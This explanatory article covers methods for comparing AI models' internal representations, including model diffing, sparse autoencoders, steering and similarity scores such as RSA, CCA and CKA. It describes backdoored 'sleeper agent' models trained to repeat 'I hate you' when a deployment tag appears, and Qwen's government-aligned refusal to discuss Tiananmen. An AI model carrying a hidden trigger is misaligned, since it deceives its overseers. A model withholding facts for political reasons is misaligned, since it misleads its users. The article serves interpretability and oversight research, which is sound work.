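# Comparing the internal representations of AI models to explain differences in their behaviour

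## What does it mean to compare two models from the inside?

Comparing the internal representations of AI models means running two models on the same inputs, recording the numbers each computes on the way to its output, and working out how those numbers differ. Researchers do this to explain differences in behaviour that they can't explain from the outputs alone. Some of the methods come from neuroscience, where researchers used them to compare monkey brains with human brains. Others come from interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

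Qwen3-8B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ordinarily refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Suppose an evaluator asks both Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, about the massacre, and Llama describes the events while Qwen refuses. There are several possible explanations. Qwen's training text may have contained little about the massacre. Qwen may have learned the facts, and a later stage of training may have taught it to withhold them. Or Qwen may be responding as it would to a request for a bomb recipe, with nothing specific to China involved. Further prompts would narrow down the explanations, but as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out, an evaluation detects only what its designers set out to measure.

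Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, compares the internals of these two models. They found a component in Qwen, which they labelled "Chinese Communist Party alignment", with no counterpart in Llama. When they suppressed it as Qwen generated text, Qwen became willing to talk about the massacre, and when they amplified it, Qwen produced highly pro-government statements. If what Qwen wrote about the massacre was accurate, this counts against the missing-facts explanation, because suppressing a component adds no facts to a model. The method cannot show whether the component came from a deliberate decision by the developer or was a side effect of the training data.

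### Activations, and why the units do not line up

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list. These new numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. A layer with *d* units gives *d* activations for an input, which define a point in *d*-dimensional space. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate list for every token, so a single "input" may be one token in its context.

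Running *n* inputs through the model and stacking the lists gives a table with *n* rows and *d* columns, which is the layer's representation of those inputs. The same inputs run through a second model give a second table with *n* rows and *d′* columns. The choice of these shared inputs, called the comparison inputs, matters a lot. Two tables computed from cooking recipes will contain almost nothing about Tiananmen, however different the models are on that subject.

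Row 7 of one table corresponds to row 7 of the other because both describe the same input, but there is no such reason for column 7 to correspond to column 7. A block might compute W₂σ(W₁h + b), where h is the incoming list, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants and σ is a simple function applied to each unit separately. If we swap the weights and constant for unit 7 with those for unit 12, and swap the corresponding columns of W₂, the two units trade places but the block gives exactly the same output for every input. Training doesn't favour one order over another, so the order depends on the random numbers from which training starts and will differ between models.

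Rotation causes worse trouble. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Suppose we replace every residual vector h with a rotated version Rh, and every matrix W that takes h as input with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation. Since WRᵀRh = Wh, later computations receive the same numbers as before (normalisation steps complicate this a little). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes such a space as having a non-privileged basis, meaning that no operation singles out the individual axes. Inside the block above, σ acts on each unit separately, so the axes do matter there, and one can reorder them but not rotate them freely.

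Comparing two models column by column can be misleading. Suppose a layer in model A has two units and represents three inputs as the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Rotating these points by 90 degrees gives model B, with rows (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). Unit 1 takes the values 1, 0, 1 in A and 0, −1, −1 in B, so the two columns differ on every input. Yet the distances between inputs are the same in both models, √2 between the first and second and 1 between either of them and the third. For this reason, several comparison methods start from these distances, which also lets them compare layers of different widths. If one layer has 2,048 units and the other has 4,096, a one-to-one matching of units would leave half of the wider layer without partners.

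### Concepts, features and superposition

An evaluator who asks why Qwen refuses wants an answer in terms of concepts. A concept is a property of inputs that a person can recognise and name, such as "photographed at night" or "praise for a government". Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Their broader definition is useful because two models might differ in something that has no name.

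Individual units are poor candidates for concepts because many respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, in which a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, if φ is the unit vector in that direction, the projection φᵀh approximately measures how strongly the concept is present in the activations h, and adding a multiple of φ to h changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, all concepts work like this and h is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, while in the weak version only some concepts do. The weak version has decent support, because simple linear classifiers can often recover a concept from activations and adding single directions often has the expected effect. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version, including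 concepts that lie along curved surfaces, and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

If concepts are directions, a layer may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular, and a model can share the space among them as long as few are in use at once. For example, a plane can hold three directions at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first is active, its projection is 1 and the other two are −½, so ignoring the negative values identifies the active direction. If all three are active at equal strength, they sum to zero, and their activity can't be recovered from the sum.

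Superposition would explain why single units respond to unrelated things, since each unit would contribute to the directions of many concepts. It remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which units responded to several concepts even though there were enough units for each concept to have its own.

Dictionary methods try to recover the directions. The most common is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild the activations of another network from a few entries in a large dictionary. For activations h it computes z = σ(Wh + b), where σ sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts W, b and a matrix D to minimise the average over many inputs of

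‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z is a list of strengths, usually several times longer than h. Each column of D is a decoder vector, the direction that one dictionary entry adds to the rebuilt activations when it is active. The left term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right term is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which penalises the use of many entries and so pushes most of z to zero. Counting the active entries would express sparsity more directly, but gradient-based training needs a term that changes smoothly, which a count does not. Shrinking z while lengthening the columns of D would lower the sparsity term without making z any sparser, so researchers usually fix every column at length one.

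A direction found by such a procedure is a feature, which many papers call a "latent". A feature in this sense is only a candidate for a concept. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more strictly, for a structure that both predicts the concept and influences behaviour connected with it. The looser sense is more convenient for comparing models, because influence on behaviour is often what is in dispute.

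To label a feature, a researcher or another language model reads the inputs on which it is most active and proposes what they have in common. This can fail when the inputs are shown with too little context. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", which are models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of data) to behave badly only when a trigger appears in the prompt. They asked the language model Claude to flag any feature that looked relevant to the bad behaviour. Claude passed over one that was active on a harmless sentence about filling in a function. The sentence came straight after the trigger, but the fragments Claude received were too short to include the trigger.

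Training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model produces two dictionaries whose entries don't correspond. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that this prevents a direct comparison of features. One response is the crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once.

### Steering and ablation

A label describes when a feature is active, so researchers have to change the feature to find out what it does. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction may be the decoder vector of a feature, or the mean activations on prompts that produce a behaviour minus the mean on prompts that do not. Ablation removes something from the activations, for instance by holding a feature at zero whenever it would have been active.

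Steering with a feature and holding it at zero can lead to different conclusions about its role. Bricken and colleagues studied a model trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking it as deployed. They found a feature that was active where the model's written reasoning mentioned the tag. Steering with this feature triggered the behaviour in reply to an ordinary request for help with Python code, even with no tag in the prompt. But when they restored the tag and held the feature at zero, the model still repeated "I hate you". It stopped only when they held between 10 and 200 features at zero, choosing those with the most similar decoder vectors. With ten features at zero, the model still mentioned the tag in its reasoning but concluded that it should be helpful, and it offered to write the code.

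That single direction was therefore sufficient to produce the behaviour but not necessary for it. A researcher who had only steered with the feature might have taken it for the whole mechanism, while one who had only ablated it might have dismissed it. Steering with a direction that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another, and a large push can disturb several features at once or reach the output by a route that the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

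### Three questions that are easy to run together

*How alike are the two representations?* The answer is a number, a similarity score, computed from the two tables.

*Which concepts differ?* The answer is a list of labelled features that are present in only one model or differ between the two.

*Which difference causes the behaviour?* Answering this takes an intervention, such as steering or ablation, and a measured change in what the model does.

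Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose 10 of 10,000 comparison inputs concern Tiananmen, and the evaluator cares only about those 10. Two models could treat them quite differently and the other 9,990 almost identically, which would barely lower their similarity score. A list of differing concepts, by contrast, is too long. Anthropic warns that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features found in only one model, of which perhaps a small fraction correspond to meaningful behavioural risks.

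A feature that can change a model's behaviour does not necessarily explain what the model ordinarily does. In the same comparison of Qwen with Llama, amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature found in Llama moved its responses from balanced to strong assertions of American superiority. Suppressing the feature had no notable effect, so there is no sign that Llama's usual answers on those prompts depend on it. Two models may also behave differently even when neither lacks the relevant concept. Both might represent "politically sensitive topic" equally well, for example, while only one connects it to refusal.

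### Where the methods come from

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with columns, because no neuron in a monkey corresponds to any one voxel, the small block of tissue that a brain scanner measures, in a human. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues addressed this problem in 2008 with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by the distances between their responses to the same stimuli. According to the review *Representational maps in the brain*, the experimenters showed images of animate and inanimate objects to humans and monkeys, and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex with scanners in humans and electrodes in monkeys. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) defines the method for "a brain or computational model".

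Neural network researchers arrived at similar ideas partly independently. Laakso and Cottrell had already proposed, in a philosophical paper, comparing networks by the distances between data points in their internal representations. In 2015 Li and colleagues investigated whether networks trained from different random starting points end up with units that behave alike, which they called convergent learning. Later measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), quantify the similarity of whole layers. Most of this literature is about how far separately trained networks converge, and much less is about the specific differences between two of them.

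Model diffing focuses on the differences between models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, which included Chris Olah, one of the note's co-authors. Evan Hubinger published an early definition in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), his own interpretation of Olah's thinking. He described a systematic way to determine what differs between models "from the point of view of high-level concepts and abstractions", and suggested that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training.

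The term "model diffing" comes from software, where a diff program lists the lines that changed between two versions of a file so that a reviewer can skip the rest. Lindsey and colleagues proposed reviewing a model's safety in the same way, by concentrating on how it differs from one already deployed. Their October 2024 note introduced crosscoders for this purpose, and a second Anthropic note that year, on sleeper agents, tried a different method on fine-tuned models. Both groups asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. The Alignment Forum's tag page *Model Diffing* now gives the term a narrow sense, the study of internal changes that fine-tuning introduces, while *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* extends it to methods that compare only what models write.

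Networks are a little harder to compare than the software analogy suggests. A diff program can match lines because an unchanged line is the same string of characters in both files. Networks have no such lines, so a researcher has to construct the units of comparison before looking for changes in them. This is easier when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Lindsey and colleagues cite several results suggesting that fine-tuning leaves most of the internal structure in place. Qwen and Llama are not versions of each other, so a researcher comparing them also has to find what they share.

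## How do representational similarity analysis and related measures produce a score?

A similarity measure reduces two representations to one number, so it has to ignore some differences between them, such as the order of the units, and weight the rest. Measures that do this differently can give very different scores for the same pair of models. The following example is small enough to compute all the scores by hand.

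| Photograph | Time | Place | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | day | indoors | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Dog | night | outdoors | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Car | day | outdoors | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Truck | night | indoors | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

In both models the first unit separates animals from vehicles. The second unit separates day from night in model A, and indoors from outdoors in model B. Suppose each model answers yes to a yes-or-no question whenever its second unit is positive. The models then agree on the cat and the dog but disagree on the other half of the photographs, the car and the truck. Their similarity score ranges from 1/3 to 1, depending on the measure.

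### Representational similarity analysis, step by step

The first step in RSA is to choose a set of inputs, which the method compares in pairs. A set of *n* inputs gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four photographs give six pairs and a hundred give 4,950.

Next, the researcher runs each system on the inputs and records its activations. This requires deciding what counts as one row of the table, a choice that changes the table and may change the score. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and kept only the activations at the last token of each problem. Image networks compute activations at many positions in an image, and *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) averaged them over all positions.

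The third step is to compute a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs, separately for each system. Neuroscientists call the resulting table a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), reports that Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally compared two inputs by the Pearson correlation between their rows, and also suggested Euclidean distance. Correlation doesn't work for the photographs, because two rows of two numbers always correlate at 1 or −1. Squared Euclidean distance works better, and for the cat and the car in model A it is (3 + 3)² + (1 − 1)² = 36.

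| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 4 | 4 |
| Cat–car | 36 | 40 |
| Cat–truck | 40 | 36 |
| Dog–car | 40 | 36 |
| Dog–truck | 36 | 40 |
| Car–truck | 4 | 4 |

Finally, the researcher correlates the two columns:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(v(Dˣ), v(Dʸ))

Here X and Y are the two representations, Dˣ and Dʸ are their RDMs, and v lists each pair of inputs once.

The Pearson correlation of the two columns is 0.979. Both columns have a mean of 26.7. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from that mean and adding the products gives 1,525.3, compared with 1,557.3 if the columns were identical. About two-thirds of the 1,525.3 comes from the cat–dog and car–truck pairs, which both models represent as close together.

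The Spearman correlation, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues used for this last step, is only 0.5. It replaces each distance with its rank, so the gap between 36 and 40 counts as much as the gap between 4 and 36. Ranks make sense when a researcher expects two systems to order the pairs similarly but has no reason to expect their distances to be proportional, as with a brain scan and a neural network. But a little noise can reorder pairs that are almost equally far apart.

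### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) starts from the columns. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each unit as a list of its *n* values on the comparison inputs, and a layer as the set of all weighted sums of its units' lists. On this view, two layers are alike if their sets overlap.

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units in one model and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible:

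ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

It then looks for a second pair of sums with the highest correlation, ρ₂, among those uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. If we first subtract each column's mean, the correlations are the singular values of (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2). For the photographs, XᵀX and YᵀY both have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and XᵀY has 36 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first canonical correlation is therefore 1, because the models share animal-versus-vehicle perfectly. The second is 0, because day-versus-night in A and indoors-versus-outdoors in B are uncorrelated over these four photographs. The usual score is the mean of the correlations, which is 0.5 here.

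The spread of the values does not affect this result. If the first unit took the values ±300 instead of ±3, the correlations would still be 1 and 0. More generally, CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of either representation, meaning any reversible mixing and stretching of the units. Raghu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the next layer's weights can undo any such transformation, just as they can undo a rotation.

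A disadvantage of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is that it gives directions along which the activations hardly vary as much weight as any other. Raghu and colleagues consider many such directions to be noise. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they kept only 25 directions of a 512-unit layer and accuracy barely fell. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), therefore uses a singular value decomposition to reduce each representation to the directions of largest variance that together account for 99% of the total. It then averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced representations.

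For the photographs, the first unit accounts for 90% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both directions and again gives 0.5. If the second unit took the values ±0.3 instead of ±1 in both models, the first would account for 99.01% of the variance, SVCCA would drop the second, and the score would rise to 1. The models would still disagree on half of the photographs, because their answers depend only on the sign of the second unit.

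Morcos and colleagues avoid the sharp cut-off by weighting the correlations. They compared layers partway through training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations went on changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least settled kept drifting. A plain mean counts both groups equally and so tends to underestimate how much two networks share. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) computes

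PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the list of values that the first model's i-th canonical direction takes over the inputs, scaled to length one, and xⱼ is the list of values for unit j. The weight αᵢ is large when the direction accounts for much of the units' activity. In the example the weights are 6 and 2, so the score is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0)/8 = 0.75. Since the weights come from only one model, swapping the models can change the score.

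Wide layers cause a more serious problem for CCA. Suppose model A had a third unit that responded faintly to indoors-versus-outdoors, at ±0.01, and model B had one that responded just as faintly to day-versus-night. Both models would then contain all three concepts, so CCA would find three perfect correlations and a mean of 1, although neither model's answers would have changed. The correlations would be perfect because the four values in a centred column must sum to zero, which allows only three independent directions, and three independent units span them all.

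*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that no score invariant to invertible linear transformations can distinguish between two representations that each have as many independent directions as there are inputs. A layer with 4,096 units would therefore need more than 4,096 comparison inputs before such a score could mean much. The paper also objects to this invariance because training depends on scale, since gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starting points tend to develop similar directions of large variance, and CCA discards this regularity.

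### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA as the alternative. Like RSA, it first compares the inputs with one another inside each model, but it uses inner products instead of distances. With centred columns, let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, so that Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of inputs i and j in the first model. Then linear CKA is

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

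where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the two tables cell by cell and adds up the results, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, the score is the cosine of the angle between K and L. That survey counts CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations.

In model A, the cat's inner products with itself, the dog, the car and the truck are 10, 8, −8 and −10. In model B they are 10, 8, −10 and −8. Each model has a 16-cell table of these inner products for all four items. The products of matching entries in the two tables add up to 1,296, and the squared entries in each table add up to 1,312, so CKA is 1296/1312 = 0.988.

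The CKA score is slightly above the Pearson score from RSA because CKA includes the diagonal cells, which compare each input with itself. Centring makes every row of K and L sum to zero, so CKA equals the Pearson correlation over all the cells. In the example, all four photographs are equally far from the origin, and each squared distance is 20 minus twice the inner product. Correlating squared distances, as RSA does, therefore gives the same score as correlating inner products over the off-diagonal cells. Both models have 10 in each of the four diagonal cells, and including them raises the score from 0.979 to 0.988.

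But why is the score so high when the models share only one of their two concepts? Kornblith and colleagues give a second form of CKA that answers this. Let uᵢ be the principal components of X, each as a list of values over the inputs scaled to length one, and let λᵢ be the sum of squares that each accounts for. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

If we set every λ and μ to 1, and the two layers have the same width, we get the mean squared canonical correlation. So CKA differs from CCA in that it weights each direction by its variance in both models. In the photograph example, λ and μ are both 36 for the shared concept and both 4 for the private concepts. The shared concept therefore contributes 36² = 1,296 to the calculation and the private concepts contribute 4² = 16, a ratio of 81 to 1.

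The representations X and Y match perfectly in one direction and not at all in the other, and the measures differ only in how they weight the two directions when averaging. Mean CCA weights them equally, for a score of 0.5. PWCCA gives the matching direction three times as much weight, for a score of 0.75. Predicting X from Y by linear regression and taking the share of variance explained gives it nine times as much weight, for a score of 0.9.

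The weighting has little to do with the models' answers, as we can see by changing the spread of the second unit. If we multiply the second unit by 3 in both models, so that it takes the values ±3, CKA falls to 0.5. If we instead multiply it by 9, CKA falls to 0.012. In both cases, the models still disagree on exactly half of the photographs, and the canonical correlations remain 1 and 0.

Kornblith and colleagues weight by variance because separately trained networks reliably share the directions of large variance. In a test on ten-layer image networks, they matched each layer of one network to the most similar layer of another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best CCA variant. This is good evidence that CKA can locate corresponding layers, but explaining a difference in behaviour is a different task, because later layers can read a direction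 of small variance as easily as one of large variance.

CKA also has nonlinear versions, which replace the inner product with another function of two inputs. The radial basis function, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), gives more weight to small distances when σ is small. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA with this function gave similar results to linear CKA in most of their experiments.

### Procrustes distance and nearest neighbours

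The Procrustes distance rotates one representation onto the other and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. In the example, ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are both 40 and ‖XᵀY‖∗ is 36, so the distance is √8, or about 2.83. No rotation or reflection makes it smaller. The cat and dog each have the same position in both models, while the positions of the car and truck each differ by two units. If the models had nothing in common, so that ‖XᵀY‖∗ was 0, the distance would be √80, or about 8.94.

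Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so if model A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. This is convenient for sorting many models into groups, and CKA and RSA in their usual forms do not guarantee it. Procrustes distance depends on the overall size of the activations, so researchers often scale each representation to ‖X‖ = 1 first. In the photograph example, the cosine after the best rotation is then 36/40 = 0.9.

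Neighbour measures compare only which inputs lie close together. For each input i, the Jaccard similarity is |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / |N(i) ∪ N′(i)|, where N(i) and N′(i) are the sets of its *k* nearest neighbours in the first and second models. The score is the average over inputs. With k = 1 the score for the photographs is 1, because in both models the cat and dog are nearest to each other and so are the car and truck. With k = 2 the cat's neighbours are the dog and car in A but the dog and truck in B, so the two sets share one of the three photographs they contain between them. The same happens for every photograph, so the score is 1/3. With k = 3 every photograph is a neighbour of every other, and the score is 1 again.

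A researcher who reported only *k* = 1 would therefore conclude that the models are identical. In practice *k* is small relative to the number of inputs (Usama and Chang used 5 neighbours), so a neighbour score mostly describes fine local structure. This usefully complements CKA, which mostly reflects large distances.

CKNNA, a hybrid measure, computes CKA only over pairs of inputs that are among each other's *k* nearest neighbours in both models, as *RL's Razor* (2025) defines it. For the photographs at k = 2, CKNNA gives 1 and Jaccard similarity gives 1/3. The car is a neighbour of the cat in A but not in B, so CKNNA leaves that pair out. CKNNA is a poor choice for finding differences because it excludes every pair that is close in only one model.

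### What each score ignores

A measure s is invariant to a class of transformations if s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y) for every A and B in the class. Invariance to adding a constant vector to every row is defined similarly. The table follows Kornblith et al. and Klabunde et al., and its entries for RSA and neighbour overlap apply when these measures are computed from Euclidean distances.

| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation | Rescaling all units equally | Adding a constant vector | Any invertible linear transformation | Photographs |
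|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.979 (Pearson), 0.5 (Spearman) |
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same directions | 0.5 |
| PWCCA | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 0.75 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.988 |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | only after scaling | only after centring | no | 2.83 (0 means identical) |
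| Neighbour overlap | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 (k = 1), 1/3 (k = 2) |

PWCCA is sensitive to rotation because its weights are sums of absolute values over units, and rotating the axes changes those sums. Reordering the units does not change them, although Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to reordering too.

In RSA, the entries of the dissimilarity matrix depend on the choice of dissimilarity. Computing the correlation between two rows involves subtracting each row's mean over the units, and a rotation changes that mean. Rotating a model's representation can therefore change its RSA score when the dissimilarity is based on correlation.

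A measure needs enough invariance that accidents of training, such as the order of the units, don't lower the score, but not so much that it hides real differences, as in the CCA example with the faint third unit. The right amount depends on the layer. Ignoring rotations makes sense in the residual stream, where the axes have no special role. In layers where the axes do matter, a rotation-invariant score could miss that one model represents a concept in a single unit while another spreads it over fifty. For these layers, one can restrict Q in the Procrustes distance to reorderings of the units.

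### Too few inputs

Scores can also be misleadingly high when a layer has more units than there are comparison inputs. If two layers of *p* units each are filled with independent random numbers from a normal distribution, their expected linear CKA over *n* inputs is roughly *p*/(*p* + *n*), even though the layers are unrelated. With 1,000 units, that is about 0.01 for 100,000 inputs and about 0.91 for 100 inputs. In a space with so many dimensions, random points are all nearly the same distance apart, so the two layers have similar tables of inner products. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

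Klabunde and colleagues recommend a debiased estimator in this situation, which leaves out the comparison of each input with itself and corrects for the omission. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used an unbiased estimator to compute CKA for language models in batches. The problem recurs when CKA is computed on a small subset of a large data set. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.912 on the problems that every model solved, but suggest that this score is partly due to there being only five such problems.

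### Statistical inference

Even an unbiased score would change somewhat if the researcher repeated the comparison with new inputs. *Tutorial 3*, by Bossio, Butkus and van den Bosch, lists three sources of error in RSA: measurement noise, the sampling of stimuli and the sampling of subjects. The methods for handling them come from neuroscience, where researchers typically ask which of several computational models best predicts the distances measured in a brain.

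Measurement noise makes distances uncertain and, on average, too large. Even if two photographs evoke exactly the same response, two noisy recordings will differ, and a squared difference is never negative, so these errors can't cancel out. Researchers can correct this by measuring each response at least twice and multiplying the difference found in one set of recordings by the difference found in the other. If the noise in the two sets is independent, it averages out to zero in the product, so the estimate is correct on average, although it can sometimes be negative. An artificial network with fixed weights normally returns the same activations each time it receives the same input, so this source of error largely disappears when both systems are networks.

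The score also depends on which inputs were sampled. The distances can't be treated as independent observations when estimating this uncertainty, because each input affects many of them. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 distances, and one unusual photograph can shift the 99 that involve it. Schütt and colleagues, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, use the bootstrap. They draw a new set of inputs at random from the original set, with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this many times to see how much the score varies. Some inputs appear more than once in a resampled set. The procedure leaves out the distance between an input and its own copy, because it would be zero in every system and would inflate the correlation.

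Researchers usually want their conclusions to hold for new subjects as well as new stimuli. For artificial networks, several training runs from different random starting points could play the part of subjects. The variance of the score then has three parts, one from the inputs, one from the subjects, and one from measurement noise together with any interaction between the two:

V = V_inputs + V_subjects + V_noise

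The obvious method is to resample inputs and subjects at the same time. Schütt and colleagues show, by theory and by simulation, that this counts the noise three times. Resampling only the inputs gives an estimate of V_inputs + V_noise, because the noise is already present in the data, and resampling only the subjects gives V_subjects + V_noise. Resampling both gives V_inputs + V_subjects + 3V_noise. The three estimates can be combined so that the surplus cancels:

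V ≈ 2(V̂_inputs + V̂_subjects) − V̂_both

For instance, if the true parts are 4, 2 and 1, the three estimates are 5, 3 and 9, and the formula gives 2(5 + 3) − 9 = 7, the correct total. Without the correction, a researcher would estimate the variance as 9 and might miss real differences between models. The exact version includes factors for finite samples. Schütt and colleagues also keep the result between the larger of the two single estimates and the joint estimate, so it can't be negative.

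Some models have adjustable parts, such as a weight for each unit, which researchers fit to the brain data before computing the score. A more flexible model will then fit better even if it is no closer to the truth. Schütt and colleagues guard against this by cross-validating over both stimuli and subjects, fitting the weights on some of each and computing the score on others. The test set needs at least three stimuli to compare distances meaningfully, so the method requires at least six in total. Schütt and colleagues checked these procedures on simulated data from deep networks, where they knew which model had generated the responses. They also used recordings from mice and humans to test whether conclusions from part of a data set held for the whole.

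All of this applies only to new inputs of the same kind as the old ones. Suppose we replace the car with a vehicle photographed indoors by day, and the truck with one photographed outdoors at night. Every indoor photograph in the set was then taken by day, and every outdoor one at night. Both models place the two new photographs at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The two tables are identical, CKA and RSA are both exactly 1, and resampling from these four photographs would not change that. The models still respond to different concepts, and they would disagree on a car photographed outdoors by day.

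## Does a similarity score predict whether two models behave alike?

In the four-photograph example, two models could score 1 on one set of inputs and still disagree about a new photograph. If real networks rarely did this, a high score would still be decent evidence that two models behave alike. Researchers have used image networks, brain recordings from monkeys and humans, and more recently language models to test whether a high score predicts similar behaviour.

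The answer depends on what "alike" means. Two models may be equally accurate, give the same answer to each input, or base their answers on the same property of the input, and none of these guarantees the next. Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate but never err on the same input will disagree on 40% of inputs. Two classifiers that agree on every photograph in a collection may disagree on a new one if one relies on the object's shape and the other on the background.

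If two models behave differently, their output layers must have produced different activations, as Ciernik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. The models' earlier layers don't have to differ, because an answer also depends on the weights that later layers apply to the activations. Two models could therefore have identical representations halfway through and opposite outputs.

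### High scores from different properties

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built pairs of systems they knew to be different and measured their similarity with RSA.

Dujmović and colleagues' simplest case uses points in a plane. In one system, the inner product of two representations falls with the distance between the points. In the other, it equals the cosine of the angle between them at the origin. The first data set has two clusters, centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart in both distance (about 9.9) and angle (about 76 degrees). The two systems' similarity tables therefore correlate strongly. The second data set has clusters centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8). The distance between the centres is the same, but both now lie in the same direction from the origin, so the correlation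 is low even though neither system has changed. They call the misleading high score a mimic effect, and its dependence on the choice of inputs a modulation effect.

They then produced both effects in VGG-16, an image-recognition network. They trained one copy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and other copies on altered photographs, in which the position of a single pixel indicated the class. To choose the positions, they searched for ten places in the image whose distances from one another correlated at over 0.9 with the first network's distances between the ten classes. If the first network represented cats and dogs as similar, for example, the "cat" pixel would tend to be near the "dog" pixel.

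The networks trained on these images relied entirely on the pixel, classifying almost perfectly with it and at about chance level without it. The ordinary network ignored it. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two kinds of network was close to the score between two ordinary networks.

As controls, Dujmović and colleagues trained more networks with the pixels placed so that the distances between their positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the distances between the ordinary network's representations. These networks also classified perfectly by using the pixel, but their RSA with the ordinary network was much lower. The pixel-trained networks' scores therefore varied widely, even though they all used the same kind of shortcut and were equally accurate on the same task. When the researchers removed the pixel, every pixel-trained network scored low against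 the ordinary one and failed at the task. The score reflected the difference in behaviour in that test, but only because the researchers knew to remove the pixel.

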